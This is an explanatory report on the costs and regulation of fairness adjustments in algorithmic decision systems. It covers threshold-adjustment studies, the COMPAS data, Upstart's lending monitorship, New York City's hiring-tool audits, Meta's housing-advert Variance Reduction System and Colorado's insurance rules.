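Narla tested one common adjustment in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Software from the Fairlearn toolkit gives each group its own cut-off score, chosen to bring the groups' results closer together, without changing the finished model. Title VII prohibits this for hiring tests, but the method costs little to apply and works even on a model bought from a vendor. The table gives some of the results with demographic parity as the target.

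| Prediction and type of model | Gap in selection rates before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Passing the bar exam, logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 point | 14.8 points |
| Passing the bar exam, gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |
| School mathematics results, gradient boosting | 23.7 points | 21.5 points | 7.6 points |
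| School mathematics results, random forest | 23.5 points | 36.3 points | 7.6 points |

The three bar exam models had almost the same gaps as one another at the start and again at the end, but one lost a point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15 each. In the school data, both models lost 7.6 points, but the gap shrank slightly for one and grew much larger for the other. On the criminal justice and income data, no model lost more than 3.5 points.

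With each model in each setting counted as a case, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points and widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5. Most of the failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups, because Narla's measure compares the best-treated group with the worst-treated, however small they are. One test set included only one Native American defendant. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. It also did so in the last one, the school random forest, once the software chose its cut-offs using records the model had not been trained on.

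A firm with a large gap can therefore probably narrow it this way, but a firm with a small gap may lose accuracy and widen it. The evidence on small gaps is limited because two of the three failures came from farm loans, where Narla compared types of business rather than groups of people.

What a business gives up to narrow a disparity also depends on the metric. For one school model, the software reduced the equalised odds gap by 64% when set to target equalised odds, but reduced the selection-rate gap by only 9% when set to target demographic parity. For one health care model, the reductions were 12% and 81%, respectively.

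A disparity ratio can improve even as a model flags far more borrowers in every group. In the consumer lending data, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that rejected everyone the model flagged would lose a large part of its business, and poorer applicants would be far worse off than before.

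Narla acknowledges that the software changed how cut-offs were set as well as narrowing the gap. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the software chose cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy, which weights accuracy among defaulters and among repayers equally. When few people default, that change alone can make a model flag many more people. Some of the measured cost therefore comes from the new objective rather than from narrowing the gap, and Narla did not run the extra test that would separate the two.

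### Accuracy at predicting what?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use the COMPAS data to argue that a loss of accuracy means little if the records used to measure it are wrong. They trained a series of models on COMPAS's risk ratings, from one that maximised accuracy to one that rated Black defendants and others as high risk at almost the same rate. Between those two models, accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else.

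They then compared both models' predictions with records of rearrests over two years. The adjusted model wrongly rated three people as high risk, down from 90. But police later rearrested 421 people it had rated as low risk, up from 231, and 143 of the additional 190 were Black. (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently, so these counts follow their explanation of each error.) Since so few false alarms remained, the adjusted model probably reached parity by rating hardly anyone as high risk.

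Critics of fairness constraints would count those 190 people as the loss in public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is a poor measure of crime. They cite evidence that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. A model that predicts arrests less accurately could therefore predict crime just as well, or better.

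This is a good reason to distrust the measured cost, but it doesn't show that the true cost is zero. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so nobody can say how many of the 190 committed one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also believe the bias extends to arrests for violent crime, which Corbett-Davies and Goel consider more reliable.

Lending has a similar problem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou's earlier study of US mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness adjustment cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about three points overall and by 15 for Black applicants, while the rate of wrongful approvals rose by 362%.

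The researchers had trained the model on lenders' past decisions, so they counted an approval as "wrongful" if a lender had refused the loan, whether or not the applicant would have repaid it. The figures therefore measure how far the adjusted model departed from past practice, not how much money a lender would lose.

### From accuracy to profit

Accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions. When the invented lender equalised its error rates, its accuracy rose from 83% to 84%, but its profit fell from 100,000 to 72,000. It made fewer mistakes overall but lent to more defaulters, and each loan to a defaulter costs it five times as much as turning away a repayer.

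In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), Kozodoi and colleagues measured profit per euro lent. They compared eight fairness methods on seven loan datasets, each with between 1,000 and more than 300,000 applicants, and treated people under 25 as the protected group. They counted rejecting a good borrower as a loss of the interest the lender would have earned, and lending to a defaulter as a loss of anything from nothing to the whole loan. They concluded that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost.

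They started from a model tuned for profit with no fairness rule, while Narla used standard model settings without tuning them for each case. The starting point matters because a firm that begins below the frontier, as the invented lender did, may narrow its gap without losing accuracy and wrongly conclude that fairness requires no trade-off.

Some costs don't appear in either measure. Kozodoi and colleagues note that replacing a lender's scoring model may require a regulator's approval, while a method that adjusts finished scores is easier to introduce. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) criticises an earlier fairness method because its developers tested it on credit data without considering whether the lending would stay profitable.

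### Upstart's alternative models

The most detailed figures on a model in commercial use come from Upstart, a US lending platform. Its model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, based partly on their education. Banks and investors fund the loans and pay Upstart fees. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, complained that using education data could disadvantage people of colour. Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. BLDS, one of the companies now suing over Regulation B, was on the monitoring team.

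For early 2021, Relman Colfax found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, and for women than for men. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the firm's chosen trigger for review. The public reports do not give the exact ratio. The firm used 0.90 instead of 0.80 because developers can test and change an automated model more easily than most hiring tests. Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a review. The choice of metric matters too, because a bank that refuses to charge high rates will reject more applicants, so more of the disparity will appear in its approvals and less in its prices.

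Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the models the monitor found by searching through combinations of inputs and technical settings.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Prediction error, in Upstart's own units | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
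| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Expected annual return on the loans | 0.45 points lower | 1.27 points lower |

Upstart would have gained from either model, because it earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts. The banks and investors would have borne the direct loss, though Upstart could have suffered later if they had taken their money elsewhere. More Black applicants would have got loans, but under Model 4 more of the loans would probably have ended in default.

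The profit forecasts may be too pessimistic. They assume that Upstart's existing model predicts correctly for every borrower, so a model with different predictions will look less profitable. Yet Relman Colfax found signs that the existing model predicted too many defaults, and that Model 4 overpredicted them least. When the monitor set aside the risk of early repayment, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. The forecasts also exclude any regulatory or reputational benefit, which the monitor did not try to measure.

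### How much accuracy Upstart should give up

Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the firm had finished the tests. The firm instead asked Upstart to apply the same approach to later versions. The two then disagreed about how much worse a less discriminatory model could be.

To measure prediction error, Upstart divides its borrowers into batches, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the batch left out. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every batch. When the monitor did this with five batches, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. Upstart launches models knowing that their performance may vary by that much, so the monitor argued that Upstart should accept an alternative model that performs up to 10 points worse. Model 2 met this condition, but Model 4 did not.

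Upstart tests both models on the same batches and examines the differences across at least 15 such comparisons. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably.

Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. A batch of unusual borrowers will raise both models' errors, so comparing the models on the same batch removes much of that noise. The monitor's limit also depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax estimated that with 15 batches the limit would be closer to five points than 10, so Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed. The extra testing would not change how much a lost point of accuracy costs an investor.

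But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor used loans made before December 2018 to train a simpler version of Upstart's model and an alternative with a smaller disparity. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five batches. The test was not fully independent, because the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove.

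Developers build the existing model to minimise error, so an alternative will often be slightly less accurate. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warns that if alternatives must be equally accurate, a firm will rarely adopt a less discriminatory model and its testing may become "window-dressing". It accepts, however, that a court might side with Upstart.

A limit that the firm already uses for other purposes would be easier to defend. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders accept a model if its performance falls by no more than 5% on later data, and might allow a less discriminatory alternative the same margin. Upstart could likewise reasonably say that 4.8 points mattered, because it usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates its model.

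The monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement on this point, though Upstart had accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use a newer search method mainly for ratios below 0.80 and keep a more traditional method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax wanted it to use the newer method, if effective, for any ratio below 0.90.

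### From past data to a live model

All these researchers tested models on past data. Such tests are good for comparing models on the same people, and they can show that a firm's current model is easy to improve on. They are much less reliable for predicting what a firm would lose after launching a model.

The cost is hard to estimate mainly because it depends on people the old model rejected, and lenders have no repayment records for them. Upstart's training data, for example, included only applicants it had approved who then accepted the loan. Upstart's results would also vary with each bank's interest rate limits, the mix of applicants and the state of the economy.

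Narla recommends monitoring after launch, which would help, but tested it only on a simulated change in disparity. To learn the real cost, a lender would have to make some loans that its current model would refuse and wait to see who repays. Upstart had switched to a newer model before anyone could try this with Model 2, so the 3.6% loss of profit remains a forecast.

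## What happened where a rule fixed the metric or the limit

Upstart and its monitor could argue for years about how much loss of accuracy was acceptable, partly because no rule set a figure. Three American authorities have come closer to setting one. New York City chose a metric for hiring tools but no threshold for passing. The Justice Department and Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed on a metric and a set of targets for housing adverts. Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a numerical test for life insurers and then adopted rules without it.

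### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions in New York City. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on a website, and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

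The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the ratio is the share of the group that scores above the median for all candidates, divided by the highest such share of any group.

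The score version can hide a large gap. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the employer plans to interview the 100 highest scorers.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 306 of 600 (51%) | 194 of 400 (48.5%) | 0.95 |
| Among the top 100 | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | 25 of 400 (6.25%) | 0.50 |

The audit would report 0.95, although a man is twice as likely as a woman to get an interview.

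Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised this metric before enforcement began. The city's first draft had compared the groups' average scores, and they showed that both versions can miss the same differences. In one of their examples, the scores of two groups follow bell curves with an average of 50 and standard deviations of 5 and 15. Both versions give a perfect ratio of 1, but an employer with a cut-off score of 60 would select about 2% of the first group and 25% of the second. With a cut-off of 40, it would select about 98% and 75%, so the second group would be worse off.

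Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements, the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Either would reveal the problem in the example. But unless the auditor knows roughly how many candidates the employer will take, both measures give cut-offs that nobody would use as much weight as the real one. If an employer always interviews the top tenth, publishing the ratio at that cut-off would be simpler. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, an AI auditing company, so they have a commercial interest in how audits are done, though anyone can check their arithmetic.

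Local Law 144 sets no minimum for either ratio, so an employer could post an impact ratio of 0.50 and legally keep using the tool under that law. But a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a Title VII lawsuit, which gives an employer with a low ratio a reason not to publish it.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices from 13 (just over 3%).

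These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description. When the investigators found no audit, the employer might have had no such tool, judged its tool to be outside the law, or ignored the law, and outsiders could not tell which. *New Research*, published by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

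The published audits are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer whose ratio is 0.50 has more reason than one whose ratio is 0.95 to decide that its recruiters don't really rely on the tool, and so to avoid posting the ratio.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day could add up quickly, but only if the city identifies the violation.

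In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. So the employers most likely to be breaking the law were the hardest to catch. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the audit as the main development in the law.

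Better enforcement would produce more published ratios but would not necessarily narrow the gaps they measure, because the law never requires employers to do so.

### Meta's targets for housing adverts

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing adverts, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within a week. It paid a $115,054 civil penalty, then the maximum under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) and to meet numerical targets under court supervision.

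"Variance" here is not the statistician's term. It compares an advert's eligible audience with the audience that actually saw it. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria and have seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw. The actual audience is the split of the advert's impressions, an impression being one display of the advert to one user. The formula is:

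variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. The system uses the sex people enter in their profiles and estimates from surname and postcode whether each user is Black, Hispanic, white or other.

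A limit on variance protects large groups better than small ones. Suppose Black users make up 8% of an advert's eligible audience but receive none of its impressions, and their share goes to the other groups. The variance is 8%, so the advert meets a 10% limit even though its adverse impact ratio for Black users is zero.

The targets required a set share of housing adverts, not all of them, to fall within 10%, and a smaller share to fall within 5%. Meta had to reach the targets in three stages during 2023 and then stay at the final level. The 2023 and 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, give the following figures for adverts with at least 300 impressions.

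| Limit on variance | Target for April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Adverts with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly higher targets. By 31 December 2023, 91.7% of them had to be within the 10% limit for sex and 81.0% for race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Meta met every target in both periods, sometimes narrowly. Guidehouse reported that 81.3% of adverts were within the limit for race in the last four months of 2023, against a target of 80.1%.

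### How the system changed who saw an advert

Meta runs an automatic auction whenever there is room for an advert on a user's screen. Each advert's value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. VRS changes the result by multiplying the bid. For example, an advert with a bid of 10, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.2 is worth 0.7 and would lose to an advert worth 1.0. If VRS doubles the bid, the advert is worth 1.2 and wins.

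*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers built the system. It periodically checks which groups have received too few of an advert's impressions. A model then decides whether to raise the bid for a particular user. The model does not receive the user's race or sex, but it receives a numerical summary of the user's activity, from which it can learn who is likely to belong to an underserved group. Separate models for sex and race vote on each decision, and the system does not raise the bid if they tie.

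The engineers tried one version that only raised bids and another that also lowered them. In a two-week trial with a control group, the first version reduced the share of adverts over the 10% limit by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The second reduced it by 76% and 54%. Simulations on past data had overestimated the second version's effect, predicting reductions of 92% and 68%.

### The reviewer and an outside test

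Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures from totals for each advert and got the same answers. It also tested Meta's methods on artificial data and found the measurements unreliable, because Meta adds random noise to its counts of estimated race to protect users' privacy. Across 30 runs on identical data, one advert's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse, cutting the share of artificial adverts within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. In 2024 Guidehouse counted every real advert with doubtful data as a failure, and Meta still met its targets.

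Guidehouse's review checked the calculation more than the adverts. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts, received no information about costs and depended on Meta for the underlying totals. Meta also proposed and paid Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to consent.

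Imana and colleagues therefore bought 36 pairs of adverts themselves, with the same content within each pair and a budget of $20 per advert. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. The adverts were for hair products, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because an unlabelled housing advert would have broken Meta's rules. They used half of the pairs to measure race and half to measure sex.

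All 18 unlabelled adverts in the race tests had a variance above 10%, and all 18 labelled ones were below it. In the sex tests, 15 of the 18 unlabelled adverts were already below 5%, so VRS had less to correct. The exact variances may be unreliable because the researchers could not see the true eligible audience. They estimated it from the average audience of the adverts that used VRS, so those adverts were bound to look close to their own average. But VRS did change who saw the adverts. Without it, Black users received 60–65% of the impressions of the hair product advert, and with it they received 43–44%.

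On average, adverts that used VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of the hair product advert, both groups compared saw less of it. A housing advert that reaches fewer people in every group may satisfy the settlement without helping anyone find a home.

As an alternative to VRS, the researchers split the same $20 equally among four separate campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did. The result shows that much of the loss in reach came from Meta's design, but the method openly selects audiences by race and sex. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers such options, so Meta would have to split the budget itself, and advocates of equal treatment would object to that too.

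Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to adverts for jobs and credit, without publishing targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as one of these, Black users still received 55–60% of the impressions, close to the result with no VRS at all. This was a small test, with one advert and three audiences. It does suggest that Meta applied the system more loosely where no court had set a limit. (The Dutch and French findings against Meta concerned job adverts outside the United States, where the settlement did not apply.)

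Meta's duty to meet the targets was due to end with the settlement on 27 June 2026. Meta had to produce a compliance report every four months, but the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report on any period after August 2024. The page therefore doesn't show whether Meta met the targets in the remaining 22 months.

### Colorado's five-point test

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Such data might include credit records or shopping habits. A disparity violates the law only if the outcome is disproportionately negative for a group and goes beyond what the data's relationship to insurance risk can reasonably explain.

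In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would have required life insurers to test for racial and ethnic disparities using a set numerical procedure. An insurer would first estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address. It would then use regression to compare approvals and premiums per $1,000 of cover for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. If a difference was statistically significant at the 5% level and was at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, the insurer would have to run further tests to find which outside data contributed to it.

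Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 5,000 white applicants and 84% of 1,000 Black applicants. Ignoring the regression's other factors, the six-point gap is 5.5 standard errors, so the insurer would have to investigate, even though the adverse impact ratio is 0.93, well above four-fifths. With the same rates but only 500 white and 100 Black applicants, the gap would be 1.8 standard errors, and the insurer would not have to investigate. The draft thus tested both size and significance, a combination the four-fifths rule leaves to its exceptions. However, the draft could miss large relative disparities when approval rates were low. An insurer that approved 10% of one group and 6% of another would pass because the gap is only four points, despite a ratio of 0.60.

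Errors in estimating race could matter as much as the choice of limit. Suppose 20% of the applicants labeled as Black are really white, and 3% of those labeled as white are really Black. If approval rates depend on applicants' true group, the insurer would measure an approval rate of 85.2% for Black applicants and 89.8% for white applicants. The true gap of six points would appear as 4.6 points, and the insurer would not have to look further.

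The Division left this five-point test out of the regulation it adopted, and the test was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its governance rules took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and it extended them to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must document how they use outside data and models, assign responsibility for them, and describe how they test for unfair discrimination, but they choose the test and the limit themselves. This puts Colorado closer to the EU AI Act, even though it started with the most complete numerical test of the three.

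### Disclosure, gaming and enforcement

| | New York City | Meta settlement | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule fixes | A metric | A metric, two limits and the share of adverts within each | Documentation and governance, without the draft's limits |
| Who sees the results | The public, if the employer posts them | The Justice Department, the reviewer and, in summary, the public | The regulator |
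| An easy way to look better | Decide that the tool is outside the law | Leave the largest adverts uncorrected | Choose a lenient test |
| Who checks | A city agency that relies heavily on what employers disclose | A reviewer with regular data, backed by a court | The regulator |
| Measured change in disparities | None | Large reductions in controlled trials | None from the draft test, which never applied |

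Meta's targets could also be gamed. Because the metric counts impressions, not people, an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance if the eligible audience was half male. The targets also count every advert equally, regardless of size. In a sample of almost 33,000 political adverts, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. A platform required to keep 81% of adverts within the limit could therefore leave the largest ones outside it and still meet the target. Imana and colleagues had no evidence that Meta had done this. They recommended enforcing the targets separately for large and small adverts, and having the reviewer compare the sizes of adverts that met and missed the limit.

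Still, Meta could not avoid its metric as easily as a New York employer could. The settlement covered all housing adverts, and Meta had to report on every completed one with at least 300 impressions. In New York, the employer decides whether the rule applies and whether anyone will find out. Setting a minimum ratio would do little to change that, and might give employers with low ratios another reason to claim that their tools are exempt.

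### Comparisons that nobody can make

The only comparisons of similar adverts with and without the rule's remedy come from the Meta case, in the engineers' trial and the 36 pairs. Guidehouse's reports have no control group and begin in January 2023, when VRS was already running. Timmaraju and colleagues published the percentage reductions in their trial but not the shares of adverts over the limit, so an outsider can't tell how bad the problem was at the start.

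The rise in the reviewer's figures for race, from 75.6% to 83.8% of adverts, may not all be progress either. In 2023 the figures included only adverts that started and finished within the same four-month period. From 2024 they included any advert that finished in the period, whenever it had started. VRS may correct long-running adverts better because it has more time to work, in which case the new counting rule would have raised the figures even if the system had not improved.

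Nobody has impact ratios from before New York's Local Law 144, or from similar employers it did not cover, so the evidence can't show whether the law narrowed disparities in hiring. Some employers may have quietly dropped a bad tool after seeing a private audit, and the public record would not show it.

The three cases also cannot show that Meta did more because it had a numerical limit. Meta also had a court order, a reviewer and a single system that its engineers could change for every housing advert at once, while New York's law applies to many employers, who often buy their tools from someone else. To isolate the effect of a numerical limit, a regulator would have to set one for some firms, require others only to report, and apply the same checks to both groups.

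## How organisations choose in practice

Few organisations have to meet a numerical limit like Meta's. Most choose their own metrics and thresholds, and researchers know about those choices mainly from interviews. The fullest account comes from US lenders, which have been subject to discrimination law for about 50 years and used scoring algorithms for most of that time.

### Inside US fair lending programmes

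Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model*, after approaching more than 100. They classed 11 as engineers, 10 as third parties such as software vendors, seven as lawyers and seven as regulators, though four people had two of these roles. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the credit laws described a unit responsible for fair lending.

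These units usually begin by rating each model by its risk to customers, so a model that approves or prices loans gets the closest attention. They then review the inputs. Some lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear connection to creditworthiness. The units also test the riskiest models for disparate impact, typically using the adverse impact ratio, the standardised mean difference or the simple difference in approval rates. Firms differ in how large a disparity triggers further work, and interviewees attributed this partly to a lack of clear guidance from regulators.

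One lender treats a model as low risk if its predictions do not widen the historical difference in default rates between Black and white borrowers. This test is weak because predictions can be right on average for a group without identifying which of its members will repay. In the hypothetical lender's case, the true default rates are 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so a model that predicted those rates would pass. It would pass even if it gave every applicant in B a 40% risk and therefore approved none of them, although 600 of the 1,000 would repay.

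### Estimating race from surname and address

Mortgage applicants may tell a lender their race, but for other loans the lender usually has to estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial mix of people who have the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Many lenders felt free to use BISG after the CFPB described it in a 2014 paper.

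Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 40,000 of its white residents. A Black person is therefore four times as likely as a white person to live there, which raises the odds that the applicant is Black from 60:40 to 240:40, and the estimated probability from 60% to 86%. An analyst can count this person as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one.

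Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity, as they could have under Colorado's draft test. If the hypothetical lender misclassified a random 20% of each group, it would calculate an adverse impact ratio of 0.82 instead of the true 0.72.

Lenders with an accepted estimate also have less reason to ask borrowers directly. They still lack a comparable method for most other characteristics, such as disability. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms tested mostly for race and sex and had little interest in going further, because regulators seemed satisfied.

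### Keeping modellers away from the data

Many lenders do not let the people who build a model see any demographic data, because they fear that a court would call using the data disparate treatment. A separate team tests the finished model, and some firms do not let the builders see the test results. One engineer said that builders were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly because of this arrangement.

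The separation stops a builder from using race as an input. But it means that the people who understand the model best can't fix its disparities, which matters more as models become more complex. Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. In one version, the builders finish the most accurate model they can and only then test it for disparities. Another lender gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

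### A tolerance of one or two per cent

When a test reveals a disparity, most lenders look for a less discriminatory model. The most thorough lenders described to Black and colleagues build thousands of candidates and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. Some interviewees, like Upstart's monitor, thought a lender should accept as much loss to reduce a disparity as it accepts for other reasons, such as when an ageing model's performance declines before retraining. Some also wanted regulators to say how much loss was acceptable.

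A tolerance of 1% also means different things at different firms, because they may measure performance by accuracy, by how well a model separates defaulters from repayers, or by expected losses. A lender that states its tolerance only in terms of accuracy has not decided how much money it is prepared to give up. At the hypothetical lender, losing 1% of its 83% accuracy means about 17 more wrong decisions in 2,000. If all 17 were rejections of applicants who would have repaid, the lender would lose 3,400 of its 100,000 profit. If all 17 were loans to defaulters, it would lose 17,000.

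The fair lending unit seldom makes the final decision. Interviewees described it as an adviser whose recommendation a business executive can reject if they accept the legal risk. Staff responsible for model performance argue with fair lending staff over the tolerance case by case, and one interviewee called these arguments the source of "half of my misery in life".

A lender that keeps a model with a disparity often prepares a memo for regulators describing the model, its inputs, its performance, the test results, any alternatives found and why the lender rejected them. At some firms, writing this justification has largely replaced the search for a better model. A lawyer at one lender said the company often did not test conventional models because they used ordinary credit data.

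### Examinations as the main motive

Financial regulators can examine lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. The interviewees told Black and colleagues that these examinations did more than private lawsuits to make lenders test their models. One interviewee who worked in insurance, where regular testing was not required, had not seen it done. Another recalled that fair lending staff used each new settlement to argue for higher standards.

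The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, they now have less reason to test, so the study may describe fair lending programmes when they were close to their strongest.

Black and colleagues found some participants through their own contacts and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. People discussing a legally sensitive subject may also make their employer sound more careful than it is. Their admissions are therefore more believable than their praise for their employer, since a lawyer has little reason to invent a failure to test. But nobody checked the accounts against the lenders' models. The interviews show that some firms use a tolerance of 1–2%, but not how common this is or how much it has reduced any disparity.

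### Firms without examiners

Most companies that use AI have no fair lending examiner to satisfy. In an early study of such firms, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners in 25 teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners to learn what product teams needed. Most earlier research had focused on statistical definitions of fairness and ways to satisfy them. Fairness tools soon followed, but Madaio, Egede and colleagues noted in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) that companies did not always use them as intended, partly for organisational reasons.

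*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, covering fairness, privacy, safety and other subjects. According to the review, more practitioners know about these problems than in 2019, the work has become more routine and professional, and more firms use toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lack training and support from their employers, and few tools fit a particular product or industry.

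Regulation gave lenders procedures and fair lending teams, which they all seem to have and other firms may not. Lenders also have at least an estimate of race, while other firms often have no demographic data. But the business side still decides what happens to a lender's model, and fairness staff in both kinds of firm have to win over colleagues informally. A lawyer in the lending study described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what they were doing.

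For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 experts about business constraints on fairness testing. In a thesis on the same subject, Smith (2025) uses "pragmatic fairness" to describe how firms under such constraints arrive at imperfect but satisfactory evaluations. This is a realistic aim, as long as the people who want to launch the model are not the only ones who decide what is satisfactory.

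The public may not want a single metric either. For *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked people to choose metrics and thresholds for a credit model. Of the 26 who concentrated on the model's decisions, only six used the same metric, or combination of metrics, for every characteristic they examined. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if, say, only the applicant's sex were changed. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a firm's preferred metric may not match its customers' idea of fairness.

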